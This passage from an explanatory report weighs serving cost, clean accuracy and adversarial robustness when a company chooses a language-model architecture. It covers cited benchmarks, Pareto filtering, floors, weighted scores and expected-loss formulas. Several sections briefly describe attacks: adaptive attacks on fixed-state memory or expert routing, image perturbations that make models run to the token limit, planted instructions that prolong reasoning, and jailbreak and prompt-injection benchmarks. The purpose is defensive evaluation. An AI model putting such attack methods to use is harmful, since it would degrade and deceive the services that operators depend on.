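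Pairing the answers can reduce that number. When two models answer the same questions, only the questions on which exactly one of them is right can distinguish them. If the first model alone is right on b questions and the second alone on c, the difference in standard errors is roughly

(b − c) / √(b + c)

A lead of six answers is 2.4 standard errors if the models disagree on six questions, but 0.9 if they disagree on 40. Fan and Tao published only the totals, so readers cannot do this calculation for the models in that paper.

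The attacks should adapt to each model, and at least one should target each design's likely weakness, such as the memory of a fixed-state model or the routing of a mixture of experts. The testers should check for gradient masking and include attacks that don't use gradients. They should also give attackers equal resources, which can mean equal attempts or equal compute. If one model needs half as much compute to run as another, an attacker with a fixed compute budget gets twice as many attempts against it. If both models fail on 5 percent of attempts, the attacker would have a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts against the less efficient model, and a 64 percent chance in twenty against the more efficient one. A good study would report both comparisons, because equal attempts suits an attacker who can only send messages to the company, while equal compute suits one who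 has a copy of the weights.

Howe and colleagues came closest to the method needed to rank architectures. They used adaptive attacks and at least three random seeds for the classification tasks, but they varied model size instead of architecture. Fan and Tao varied architecture, but they used a static test and reported no repeated runs. Le Mercier and colleagues also compared a matched pair of models, but the transformer already scored at chance level on RoBench-25. Moonshot's three models are the best matched among large hybrids, but its researchers measured only their clean accuracy.

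Researchers could answer much of this question by running Howe and colleagues' attacks on Fan and Tao's three models, fine-tuning each model several times. This would need no new pre-training, but it wouldn't measure the variation between pre-training runs. It would also reveal little about jailbreaks or long documents. A better experiment for those would be to give Moonshot's three models the same safety training and then attack them.

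## How cost is measured, and what multi-criteria evaluations have found

A buyer has to decide what to count as cost. Peak memory, the most memory a model uses at any moment, determines which chips can run it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) uses peak memory because readings at the start and end of a run could miss the peak. Time to first token is the wait before an answer starts, and time per token is how long each later token takes. Throughput under load is the number of tokens a server generates per second across all its users. Energy is power multiplied by time.

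Price depends heavily on throughput:

price per token = server cost per hour / tokens generated per hour

If a chip costs $3 an hour and generates 100 tokens a second for a single user, a million tokens cost $8.33. If batching requests from many users raises the total to 2,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.42, although each user may wait longer. A model that is fast for one user may therefore not be the cheapest way to serve many users at once.

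### Different measures, different winners

*EfficientLLM*, a benchmark submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, shows that the ranking of architectures depends on what is measured. It compares four kinds of attention in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters trained for the study. At 1.5 billion parameters, multi-query attention, in which all query heads share one set of keys and values, used the least memory (42.24 GB). Grouped-query attention was the fastest, though by only about 1 percent, and latent attention predicted text best. At 0.5 billion parameters, sparse attention drew the least power of the four. In a separate comparison of designs without standard attention, Mamba used the least memory and power but predicted text less well than the transformers.

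These architecture figures come from pre-training, so they are only a proxy for the cost of serving, as is Fan and Tao's fine-tuning memory. The benchmark's "energy consumption" is also average power in watts, so a design with a lower figure can cost more in electricity if it takes longer. For example, a design that draws 500 watts for 12 seconds uses 6,000 joules, while one that draws 600 watts for 9 seconds uses 5,400.

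Memory readings can also be misleading. In the benchmark's inference tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits took up 19.49 GB, although its weights should need only about 0.75 GB. Serving software often reserves spare memory for future caches, which probably explains most of the difference. A buyer checking whether a model fits on a small chip should set that reservation as low as the workload allows before measuring.

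### Why fewer operations may not save time

A fixed-state model would save almost nothing on the company's 500-token messages. With Llama-3.1-8B, the chip reads 16 GB of weights and only 65.5 MB of cache for each generated token, so removing the cache would cut the data read by 0.4 percent. In prefill, each token needs about 16 billion operations for the weights. Attention to an average of 250 earlier tokens adds about 0.13 billion, or less than 1 percent.

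If the chip serves 64 such messages at once, it still reads the weights only once per step, but the caches total 4.2 GB, about a fifth of all the data it reads.

On short prompts, a hybrid can even be much slower. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, gave nine small models 1,085 multiple-choice questions that required a one-letter answer. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a standard transformer, took 0.072 seconds per question. Qwen3.5 2B, from the hybrid family described earlier, took 0.267 seconds, nearly four times as long, although both models generated two tokens per answer. The difference between their accuracies, 67.1 and 65.0 percent, was not statistically significant.

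Cersosimo gives no reason for the delay. The hybrid has about a third more parameters, but that alone can't explain it. A plausible cause is less mature software for fixed-state layers, which MiniMax complained about. Fixed overheads seem to matter a lot at this scale, since SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters was also slower than the 1.7-billion version (0.074 seconds against 0.058). If a provider charged the same price per token for both Qwen models, the buyer's bill would not reflect the difference in speed.

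Mixtures of experts can disappoint in the same way. Manik and Wang (2026) ran seven models on an H100, one request at a time, in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*. The table shows the range of average times across three prompt styles for four of them.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Peak memory | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 8.2 billion | 15.3 GB | 7.0–7.7 s |
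| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 3.3 billion | 57.6 GB | 14.7–15.3 s |
| Gemma-4-E4B (dense) | 4.5 billion | 14.9 GB | 3.7–4.7 s |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (mixture of experts) | 3.8 billion | 48.1 GB | 7.3–10.6 s |

In both families, the model with fewer active parameters took about twice as long. Memory speed can't explain this. An H100 reads 3.3 billion two-byte weights in about 2 milliseconds, but each token took at least 29 milliseconds, based on 15 seconds per answer and answer-length limits that averaged 512 tokens across the four tests.

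Manik and Wang did not isolate the cause, but one possibility is that general-purpose software can split a mixture of experts into many small operations, each with its own starting delay. Software written for these models might well reverse the order. Batching would spread the delays over more requests, but different requests also activate different experts, so the chip would have to read more of the weights at each step. The operation count is useful for estimating a model's potential speed, but only a trial on the company's own chip and serving software can establish its actual speed.

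### When time is a good guide to energy

Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, measured six models on five software engineering tasks, using three machines. Energy use and running time had a correlation of 0.987 on logarithmic scales, and the researchers conclude that a buyer who optimises one effectively optimises the other.

That is sound advice for choosing a model on one machine. Energy is power times time, and running times in the study ranged from about a minute to about 20 hours, so they varied far more than power did between machines. But the differences in power matter when the buyer is choosing the machine. The table gives the study's results for one model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on the same log-parsing task with the same style of prompt. The last column is energy divided by time.

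| Machine | Time | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First server | 62.1 s | 0.0053 kWh | 307 W |
| Second server | 110.6 s | 0.0140 kWh | 456 W |
| Workstation | 264.2 s | 0.0086 kWh | 117 W |

The workstation took 2.4 times as long as the second server but used 39 percent less energy.

Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware*, found the same kind of reversal on smaller devices. They ran compressed and uncompressed versions of several small models on 1,531 MMLU questions. A server's graphics chip was the fastest, but a Jetson Orin, a compact low-power computer, used the least measured energy. They measured the energy use of the whole Jetson at the wall socket, but only that of the server's processor and graphics chip, so the true energy gap is probably wider.

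Running the models on the server's ordinary processor was worst on both counts. For the larger models, prefill took 17 to 22 milliseconds per token, so a user who sent a 500-token message would wait 8.5 to 11 seconds for the first output token. At the Jetson's rate of about 1 millisecond or less per token, the wait would be around half a second. A model's file size was a poor predictor of its speed and accuracy. Compressed versions of Phi-2 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 were about the same size, but Llama was faster and more accurate.

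Khatib and colleagues then added a hypothetical delivery delay of 30 or 60 milliseconds per token to the server's times, to represent a distant user. This made the Jetson more competitive where speed mattered most, while the server kept its advantage for the more accurate models. A 30-millisecond delay per token would add 6 seconds to a drafted reply of 200 tokens but would hardly matter for a one-word label. Real networks can send one token while the server computes the next, so the actual penalty may be smaller.

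### Which models remain after the comparison

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) is the evaluation closest to the company's task. It tested how well 41 open models, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters, sorted short user messages by intent without labelled examples. Eight datasets counted towards the overall score, three of them from real online businesses. The evaluation then compared accuracy, latency and number of parameters across the 40 models tested under the standard protocol. Eleven were Pareto-efficient, and nine of those had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

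Mistral-7B-Instruct had the highest average accuracy, 66.0 percent, and took 48.5 milliseconds per message. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 63.2 percent in 20.8 milliseconds. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was not Pareto-efficient because it was both slower and less accurate than Mistral. But Pareto efficiency is a weak reason to choose a model. When parameter count is one of the criteria, the smallest model is always Pareto-efficient, even if it sorts messages badly.

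The number of labels also matters. On a dataset with seven intents, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80 percent. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4 percent there but averaged 20.8 percent overall. On a dataset with 53 intents from a fantasy cricket company, the best model scored 53.7 percent. The company choosing an architecture has four labels, so many cheap models might be accurate enough, and it could choose between them on cost and robustness.

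Ganesh and colleagues also introduced random typing errors into 500 messages from one dataset. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.3 percentage points, while Qwen2-7B-Instruct lost 11.7 and a reasoning model of similar size lost 25.9. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not among the eleven efficient models, so a buyer who kept only those would have excluded it before testing robustness. It would almost certainly join them if resistance to typing errors were a fourth criterion.

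Qwen2.5's advantage is smaller than the drops suggest, though. With typing errors, Qwen2 fell from 71.8 percent to about 60.1, and Qwen2.5 fell from 62.4 to about 61.1. The one-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance on 500 messages, and the researchers generated only one random set of errors.

In Manik and Wang's comparison, the best model depended on the memory budget. The overall score combined tests of mathematics, science and truthfulness. Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored highest, at 77.6 percent with a plain prompt, but needed 48.1 GB of memory. Gemma-4-E4B needed 14.9 GB and scored 75.8 percent when the prompt included worked examples. The difference in score was not statistically significant. Gemma-4-E4B was the best choice within budgets of 16, 24 and 48 GB. The larger model exceeded the 48 GB budget by less than 0.1 GB, so a slightly different setup could have changed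 the result for that budget.

*Tug of Watts* (Sudhi, Billi and colleagues, 2026) compared the energy use and accuracy of 13 models on medical questions, each before and after fine-tuning. Nine of the 26 variants were Pareto-efficient. Size again did not reliably predict energy use. Llama-3.2-1B used 0.012 kWh for the whole test, while the smaller Qwen3-0.6B used 0.022 kWh. The energy figures are partly estimates, because the software measured the graphics chip's power directly but modelled that of the processor and memory.

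The published table accounts for only eight of the nine efficient variants. The ninth is probably the original Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 48.7 percent. The original Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.9 percent with the same energy use to three decimal places, so Qwen is efficient only if it used very slightly less energy. Few buyers would give up 12 points of accuracy for a saving too small to appear in the table. Sudhi and colleagues similarly object that a Pareto comparison ignores options just behind the best ones, and they also rate each model by its distance from an ideal point.

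In the coding study, Astekin and colleagues compared a single query to a model with arrangements of one, two or four agents. The four-agent version used 6.36 times as much energy as the single query and took 6.07 times as long on average, yet the single query had the highest average accuracy on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, detecting security flaws, four agents scored 5.7 points higher than a single query, so a company might accept the extra energy use and time if a missed flaw would be expensive. Of 66 Pareto-efficient configurations, 36 used a single query, 23 used one agent and only one used four agents.

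### How many evaluations include an attack

HELM, which Stanford researchers published in 2022, was an early attempt to report accuracy, robustness and efficiency together. It tested many models under the same conditions and gave several measures for each instead of one score. Its robustness tests mostly used input changes such as misspellings, which are closer to ordinary noise than to an attack optimised against a model.

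None of the seven later evaluations described so far in this section has an adversarial criterion. Ganesh and colleagues come closest by including typing errors. Manik and Wang use the word "robustness" for a check that their rankings hold in a larger sample, and Cersosimo leaves robustness to future work. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) measures accuracy, processing speed and performance on text with deleted or repeated characters and odd capitalisation, but these changes are not chosen to mislead the model.

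Three evaluations from 2025 and 2026 cover all three criteria. *AQUA-LLM* (2025) measures accuracy, latency and the success of prompt injection for quantized models that answer cybersecurity questions. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* compares small models on MMLU, resistance to jailbreaks, memory, latency and energy. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* measures latency, peak memory, jailbreak success and the quality of the aligned models' answers.

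| Evaluation | Cost measures | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| *EfficientLLM* | Memory, latency, throughput, power | None |
| Cersosimo | Latency, tokens generated | None |
| Manik and Wang | Latency, peak memory | None |
| Astekin and colleagues | Latency, energy | None |
| Khatib and colleagues | Latency, file size, energy | None |
| Sudhi and colleagues | Energy | None |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Latency, memory, parameters | Random noise |
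| *Going Deeper With Memories* | Processing speed | Random noise |
| *AQUA-LLM* | Latency | Prompt injection |
| *Securing LLMs in the Wild* | Latency, memory, estimated energy | Jailbreaks |
| *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* | Latency, peak memory | Jailbreaks |

The last three also have limitations. *AQUA-LLM* measures accuracy on sets of 50 or 100 questions, and with 100 questions a score of 70 percent has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* calculates energy by multiplying latency by an assumed 50 watts, so its energy figures must rank the models in the same order as latency, and a buyer who used both would count speed twice.

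None of the three studies isolates the effect of architecture either. One compares quantized models, another compares released models that differ in many ways, and the third compares alignment techniques. Fan and Tao compared architectures on clean and adversarial accuracy but did not measure inference cost. A company that wants all three figures for two competing architectures will probably have to measure them itself.

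### Attacks that raise the bill

An attacker may try to make a model use more time and energy, whether or not its answer is right. A language model generates text until it produces a special end token, and each token takes time and energy. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) describes altered images that make the end token less likely and cause a model to repeat itself. The researchers tested the attack on four models that read both images and text, and limited the output to 1,024 tokens. A model that would normally describe an image in 50 tokens would take roughly twenty times as long to reach that limit.

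*VLMInferSlow* (2025) studies similar attacks by people who can't see inside the model. It measures the slowdown as

(time with altered image − time with original image) / time with original image × 100%

so a result of 100 percent means that the answer took twice as long. It reports the increases in output length and energy in the same way.

Models can also run for far too long without an attacker. In the coding study, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B took about 20 hours on one set of log-parsing runs, 137 times as long as Qwen3-4B on the same machine. Astekin and colleagues think it generated far too much text. An attacker who could trigger this behaviour could keep a server busy with very few requests. In reasoning models, a planted puzzle or distraction may also prolong the reasoning while the final answer stays short and looks normal.

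*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) treats such attacks as a separate class of threat. It cites earlier attacks on networks that use less computation on easy inputs, where an attacker can try to remove the saving by making every input look difficult. The main architectures compared here are less exposed to this. A mixture of experts usually activates the same number of experts for every token. If the experts are on different chips, though, text that sends most tokens to the same few experts could in principle overload one chip while the others wait.

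A prolonged answer takes up no extra memory in a fixed-state model, but the model still has to compute the extra tokens.

### What a budget cap costs

The obvious remedy is to limit how many tokens a model may generate. Suppose ordinary answers average 100 tokens and 1 percent of requests come from an attacker who always reaches the limit. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the average is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 16,000 = 259 tokens

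so that 1 percent of requests multiplies the total output by about 2.6. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the average is 109, an increase of 9 percent. The company's sorter needs only a few tokens for its label, so it could set a very low limit. It would also need a limit on the length of incoming messages, because a novel-length message makes prefill expensive even if the answer is one word.

A limit on output tokens that suits one model can sharply lower another's score. Ganesh and colleagues allowed every model 20 output tokens, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored zero on one dataset because its reasoning used them all before it gave an answer. Phi-4-Reasoning had a similar problem in Manik and Wang's tests. With a limit of 512 tokens, it scored at most 4 percent on school mathematics problems, and the scoring software could not extract a final answer from at least 95 percent of its outputs.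 When the researchers searched the full text for likely answers, the score rose to between 45 and 51 percent. The outputs averaged about 2,000 characters, which is close to 512 tokens, so the limit probably cut many of them short, but the model also ignored the required format.

A gentler cap, used by Wu and colleagues, stops the reasoning and asks the model for its answer. This avoids blank answers but can still reduce robustness, since QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions much less often when its reasoning budget was small. A company that caps reasoning to control its bill should therefore test for prompt injection with the same cap.

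## Combining cost, accuracy and robustness into one choice

Once the company has measured cost, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for each candidate, it needs a rule for choosing. It can discard every model that is worse than another on all three criteria. It can set minimum standards on some criteria and optimise the rest. Or it can combine all three into one number, such as a weighted score or an expected financial loss. These rules can lead to different choices from the same figures, as three invented candidates illustrate.

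| Model | Serving cost per 1,000 messages | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $0.50 | 95% | 80% |
| Birch | $0.40 | 92% | 69% |
| Cedar | $0.30 | 90% | 60% |

### Discarding what another model beats

All three models are Pareto-efficient, since each cheaper model is also less accurate and less robust. Suppose a fourth model, Dogwood, cost $0.45 and scored 91 percent on clean messages and 66 percent under attack. The company could rule it out because Birch is cheaper and scores higher on both.

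This rule requires no judgement about which criterion matters most. Siraj and Barbati (2026) use it in *When Is Smaller Greener?* as the first step in choosing models for AI agents. They point out that the result depends only on how the candidates rank on each measure, so changing the units or weights cannot affect it.

It does assume that the table is complete and the figures are right. Britain's Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), warns against eliminating options while cost is still missing from the comparison. Leaving out robustness is just as risky, and would have ruled out Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the comparison by Ganesh and colleagues. Small differences can also be due to chance. If the company tested Birch and Dogwood on 1,000 separate messages each, their one-point gap in clean accuracy could easily be.

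The company should also check legal and technical requirements first. If data-protection rules prevented it from using Birch, Dogwood would be a candidate again, because neither Alder nor Cedar beats it on every criterion.

In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST recommends a Pareto comparison for accuracy and robustness. It wants researchers to evaluate a new defence on all the relevant attributes together, and says that a defence can't simply be called an improvement if it is better on one attribute but worse on another. According to NIST, there is no mathematically best trade-off in most cases, so organisations may have to decide what to prioritise for each system and use. NIST deliberately doesn't specify how they should decide.

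NIST says that maximising every attribute at once "may not be possible", while Vassilev of NIST calls it impossible in conference slides. NIST's more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because Howe and colleagues made text classifiers much more robust, usually without any loss of clean accuracy. If a model is not yet Pareto-efficient, its developer can improve it on one criterion without making it worse on another.

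### Floors and ceilings

With three efficient models left, the company could set minimum standards and take the cheapest model that meets them:

minimise c, subject to A ≥ A_min and R ≥ R_min

Here c is the serving cost, A is clean accuracy and R is accuracy under attack. Minimizing c while setting floors for A and R is the epsilon-constraint method, which Siraj and Barbati trace to a 1971 paper by Haimes and colleagues. With floors of 90 percent for A and 65 percent for R, Cedar fails and the company chooses Birch. If the company raises the floor for R to 70 percent, it has to choose Alder. When two models tie on cost, the company should also compare their A and R, or it could choose a model that is worse on one and no better on the other.

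The main argument for floors is that they don't require putting a dollar value on harm. A company may be sure it doesn't want strangers to be able to trick its assistant into revealing customers' addresses, without being able to say how much each address is worth. A floor also prevents a very low price from making up for very poor robustness. Siraj and Barbati treat data protection and minimum safety as constraints for this reason, since efficiency can't compensate for a model that isn't legally allowed to process the data.

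A floor still implies an exchange rate between cost and robustness. Suppose one message in a hundred is an attack. Per 1,000 messages, Birch gets 3.1 attacks wrong and Alder gets 2.0 wrong. A company that keeps its floor at 65 percent to save $0.10 accepts 1.1 more successful attacks, so it implicitly values preventing each one at less than about 9 cents. That might be reasonable for misfiled spam, but it would be far too low for leaked addresses. Comparing the winners under several floors is a good way to catch such mistakes.

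The company can often derive a floor for R from the number of attacks it expects and the number its staff can handle. If it expects 20 attacks a day and its staff can clean up after five successful ones, R must be at least 1 − 5/20, or 75 percent. Siraj and Barbati derive their reliability floor in a similar way. An agent that must complete a task with 95 percent probability in at most two independent attempts needs a success rate of at least 78 percent per attempt.

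When a model must meet a minimum accuracy, a small measurement error can change whether it passes. On 300 hostile messages, a model whose true accuracy is exactly at the 65 percent floor would score 69.5 percent or more about one time in twenty. A company that wanted to limit the chance of accepting such a model to one in twenty would have to reject Birch, which scored 69 percent, or test it on more messages.

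Whether a model meets a ceiling on waiting time also depends on the hardware. In *Transferable Latency Prediction for Fast LLM Screening on Heterogeneous Edge Devices*, Tu, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured 8.42 tokens per second for the SmolLM2 family on a small single-board computer and 64.38 on a desktop-class graphics chip. At those speeds, a 200-token reply would take about 24 seconds on the first and 3 seconds on the second. The researchers use predicted latency to narrow the list of models before running full tests on the target device, then look for Pareto-efficient combinations of latency and quality.

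Sometimes no model meets every minimum requirement. Siraj and Barbati consider this a useful result because the company then knows to redesign the task, for example by having a person approve any action that can't be undone.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score gives each criterion a weight, w, and each model a score, v, on that criterion, and adds up the products:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

The weights sum to 1. To put dollars and percentages on a common scale, analysts often give the best available option 100 points on each criterion and the worst 0. On this scale, Alder gets 0 points for cost and 100 for each of the other two criteria, and Cedar gets the reverse. Birch gets 50 for cost, 40 for clean accuracy and 45 for accuracy under attack.

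Suppose the company cares most about cost and gives it a weight of 0.6, with 0.2 each for accuracy and robustness, so that Cedar gets the highest total score. Someone objects that a difference of 20 cents per thousand messages is too small to span the full range of points, and suggests a cost scale that runs from $2.00 (0 points) to free (100 points). The other scores and all the weights stay the same.

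| Model | Cost score, scale of $0.30–$0.50 | Total | Cost score, scale of $0–$2.00 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0 | 40 | 75 | 85 |
| Birch | 50 | 47 | 80 | 65 |
| Cedar | 100 | 60 | 85 | 51 |

Alder now wins easily and Cedar comes last, although nothing about the models has changed. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) warns that if the weights stay constant, the ranking depends on the choice of scoring scales.

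The usual remedy is swing weighting, in which the company weights cost by how much it cares about the difference between the most and least expensive candidates, rather than by how important cost is in general. A 2024 UK government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, illustrates this with the choice of a family car. Safety should have little weight if all the cars are about equally safe, even though it is important.

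People find it hard to adjust the weight on each criterion for the range of its values. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 when choosing between three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the price scale runs only from the lowest of these prices to the highest, the cheapest car wins, even though the most expensive one is better in every other respect. Fully correcting the weights for the ranges would reduce the weight on price to 0.18, and the most expensive car would win by 8.2 points to 1.8.

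But studies that Monat reviews found that people correct their weights much less than they should. On an index where 1 is a full correction and 0 is none, two of the studies found an average of 0.34, and another found 0.62 with swing weighting. With weights corrected to that degree, the cheapest car would still win, by about 5.1 points to 4.9. Monat therefore prefers to set the ends of each scale at what the buyer would consider excellent or unacceptable, regardless of the options available. The $0–$2.00 scale above is set this way.

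A weighted score can also make a sensible compromise impossible to choose. On the original scale, Alder's and Cedar's totals always add up to 100, so at least one of them has 50 points or more. Birch's total cannot exceed 50, because none of its three scores does. No weights can therefore put Birch alone in first place, even though it was the natural choice with a robustness floor of 65 percent. Marler and Arora, in *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, cite research on the method's difficulty in representing all Pareto-efficient options, and identify further problems with using weights to state preferences in advance.

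Adding up scores also assumes that the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on a third. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to watch for people who answer "it depends" when asked to compare criteria. This assumption may well fail for the company. If a model is so easy to fool that a person has to check every message, that person will also correct most of its ordinary mistakes, so clean accuracy becomes less valuable.

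Despite these problems, weights are useful because the company has to write them down, so anyone who disagrees can change one and see what happens. In the UK guide's example, option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising one criterion's weight from 50 to 60 percent and lowering two others by 5 percentage points each puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. An earlier table in the example gives C 40 points on the first criterion, but these calculations use 80 without explanation. With 40, C would have lost under both sets of weights. A reader can discover this only because the guide prints every score and weight.

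The company doesn't have to agree on exact weights either. Siraj and Barbati scored three invented models on energy, cost and time, using every combination of weights in steps of 0.01. One model won with 66 percent of the combinations, another with 33 percent and the third with less than 1 percent. With Alder, Birch and Cedar on the original scale, Cedar wins only if cost gets more than half the weight. The staff can then discuss whether 20 cents per thousand messages matters more than 5 points of clean accuracy and 20 points of robustness together.

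### Expected loss per request

Converting everything into money answers that question directly. Let a be the share of requests that are attacks, L the loss from an error on an ordinary request, and M the loss from an error on an attack. An ordinary request occurs with probability 1 − a, and the model gets it wrong with probability 1 − A. An attack occurs with probability a, and the model gets it wrong with probability 1 − R. The expected loss per request, including the serving cost, is therefore

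c + (1 − a)(1 − A)L + a(1 − R)M

To set L and M, the company can ask what financial loss would be as bad as the error. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) defines the price of an error by indifference in roughly this way. It also prices each second of waiting and each request the model declines to answer, and the company could add both to the formula.

Suppose a clerk earning $18 an hour needs 20 seconds to redirect a misfiled message, so L is $0.10. Suppose a successful attack leads to an undeserved $20 refund, and staff catch nine in ten of these refunds, so M is $2.00. If 1 percent of messages are attacks, the expected loss per 1,000 messages is $9.45 for Alder, $14.52 for Birch and $18.20 for Cedar.

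These figures also imply swing weights. Between Alder and Cedar, the difference in serving cost is worth $0.20, the difference in clean accuracy $4.95 and the difference in robustness $4.00. As shares of the total, these give weights of 0.02, 0.54 and 0.44, so the company's original weight of 0.6 for cost was far too high for such a small price difference. UK government policy similarly allows weighted scoring in public spending decisions only for narrowing down a long list, and requires cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the final comparison.

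### A break-even point for two real models

Fan and Tao advise readers to choose between their models according to what the application needs. The expected-loss formula turns this advice into numbers. On the corrected four-task averages, Transformer++ leads by 1.575 percentage points on clean inputs (85.05 percent against 83.475) and GLA leads by 1.9 points under attack (74.1 percent against 72.2). GLA has the lower expected loss when

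s + a × 0.019 × M > (1 − a) × 0.01575 × L

where s is the amount that GLA saves in serving cost per request. If the serving costs are equal, s is zero, and GLA wins only when attacks exceed a share of

a = 0.01575L / (0.01575L + 0.019M)

When both kinds of error do equal harm, the break-even share of attacks is about 45 percent of requests. Few services face that many attacks, so Transformer++ would normally be the better choice. When a successful attack does twenty times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share falls to about 4 percent.

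Without attacks, GLA can win only by being cheaper. If an ordinary error costs $0.10, GLA has to save about $0.0016 per request. At $0.42 per million tokens, the price in the earlier batching example, processing a 500-token message costs about $0.0002, so GLA would have to save more than seven times the serving cost, which is impossible. Even if an ordinary error cost one cent, GLA would need to save about three quarters of the serving cost. When the texts are short, a difference of one or two points in clean accuracy can easily outweigh any saving from a more efficient architecture.

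These inputs are much too uncertain to base a real choice on, because sampling error alone could shift GLA's lead under attack by two points. In the table, only GLA's accuracy under attack changes.

| GLA's accuracy under attack | Lead over Transformer++ | Break-even share of attacks, M = L | Break-even share of attacks, M = 20L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | −0.1 points | GLA never wins | GLA never wins |
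| 73.1% | 0.9 points | 64% | 8.0% |
| 74.1% (measured) | 1.9 points | 45% | 4.0% |
| 75.1% | 2.9 points | 35% | 2.6% |
| 76.1% | 3.9 points | 29% | 2.0% |

A change of two points in either direction is enough to make GLA the better choice at 2 percent attacks or to rule it out at any level. The task matters as much. On film reviews, Transformer++ leads by 0.5 points on clean inputs and GLA leads by 3.7 under attack, so with equal losses GLA would be the better choice above 12 percent attacks. On the inference task MNLI, Transformer++ leads by 2.6 points on clean inputs and GLA by 1.5 under attack, which raises the break-even share to 63 percent. The company would have to measure both models on its own messages before using the formula to choose between them.

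### Attackers respond to the choice

The formula treats a as a fixed property of the company's inbox, but attackers tend to return to what works. Suppose every successful attack leads to three more attempts on average, because the sender tries again or tells others. One original attempt then grows into a total of

1 / (1 − 3(1 − R))

attempts. With Transformer++'s accuracy under attack, the total is about 6.0, and with GLA's it is about 4.5. A lead of 1.9 points in robustness would reduce the number of attacks by a quarter, which is a benefit that the simple formula misses. If each success led to four more attempts instead of three, attacks on either model would keep multiplying until the company intervened.

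The response can also work in the company's favour. NIST notes that adversarial testing before deployment may close off enough routes that a successful attack takes more effort than attackers are willing or able to make. A model just hard enough to fool might then face almost no attacks while a slightly weaker one faces many, but an average with *a* held constant would treat the two as nearly equal.

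R also changes, because it is measured with attacks that existed before the company chose the model. Suppose M is 20L and 5 percent of requests are attacks, so that GLA is better by only 0.004L per request. If attackers then found a method that reduced GLA's accuracy under attack to 50 percent, the additional loss would be 0.24L per request, about sixty times that advantage. The same could happen to Transformer++. The company should therefore recalculate the expected loss with much lower values of R, preferably from adaptive tests, and check whether the result would be acceptable.

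### Losses too large to average

Using expected loss also means assuming that the company cares only about the average. For example, a more robust model for handling refunds might cost $1,000 a year more to run, while the cheaper one has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of allowing a fraud that costs $1 million. The expected loss from fraud is $500 a year, so the cheaper model is the better choice by this measure. But a company with $300,000 in the bank would not survive the fraud, and it might sensibly pay the extra $1,000. The probability is also little more than a guess. If the true chance were 1 in 600, the expected loss would be about $1,670 a year, and the robust model would be the better choice even by this measure.

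NIST describes accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. Multiplying the worst-case loss by a small, uncertain probability makes it look minor. Where a single error could be ruinous or seriously hurt someone, it is safer to require a minimum level of robustness. For the same reason, Siraj and Barbati apply their reliability constraint before any weights. Even someone who puts all the weight on cost then can't select an unreliable model for a task with irreversible actions.

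The company would probably do best to combine these methods. It could remove models that break a legal requirement or fall below a set minimum, discard those that another model clearly beats, and then compare the expected losses of the rest over a range of values for a, R and M. If the same model has the lowest expected loss throughout a plausible range, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, the company knows which figure to measure next.

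Even a model that meets the floor could fail badly, because no test covers every attack. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. It suggests that organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings may need measures beyond testing. The most direct measure here is to reduce M. If the system can't issue a refund of more than $50 without a person's approval, no single attack can cost the company more than $50 in refunds, whichever model it uses. The company would also need a daily limit on total refunds, since a hundred successful attackers could still take $5,000.

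## When resource limits should override peak accuracy

Comparing expected losses makes sense only among models that the company can run. Some resource limits are hard, meaning that spending more money would not remove them, so a model that breaks one is not an option however accurate it is. For example, a customer's existing phone has a fixed amount of memory, a fraud check has to finish before the payment goes through, and a contract may forbid sending customer data off the premises. By contrast, the company can raise its budget if the extra accuracy is worth the money.

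Resource limits are often less strict than they look. A rule that keeps data on the premises excludes outside providers, but a company with its own servers could still run a large open-weight model. A model too big for a device at 16 bits per weight may fit at 4, and a faster chip may meet a deadline that the current one misses. Before dropping the most accurate model, the company should find out what lifting the limit would cost.

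### A measured case on a laptop

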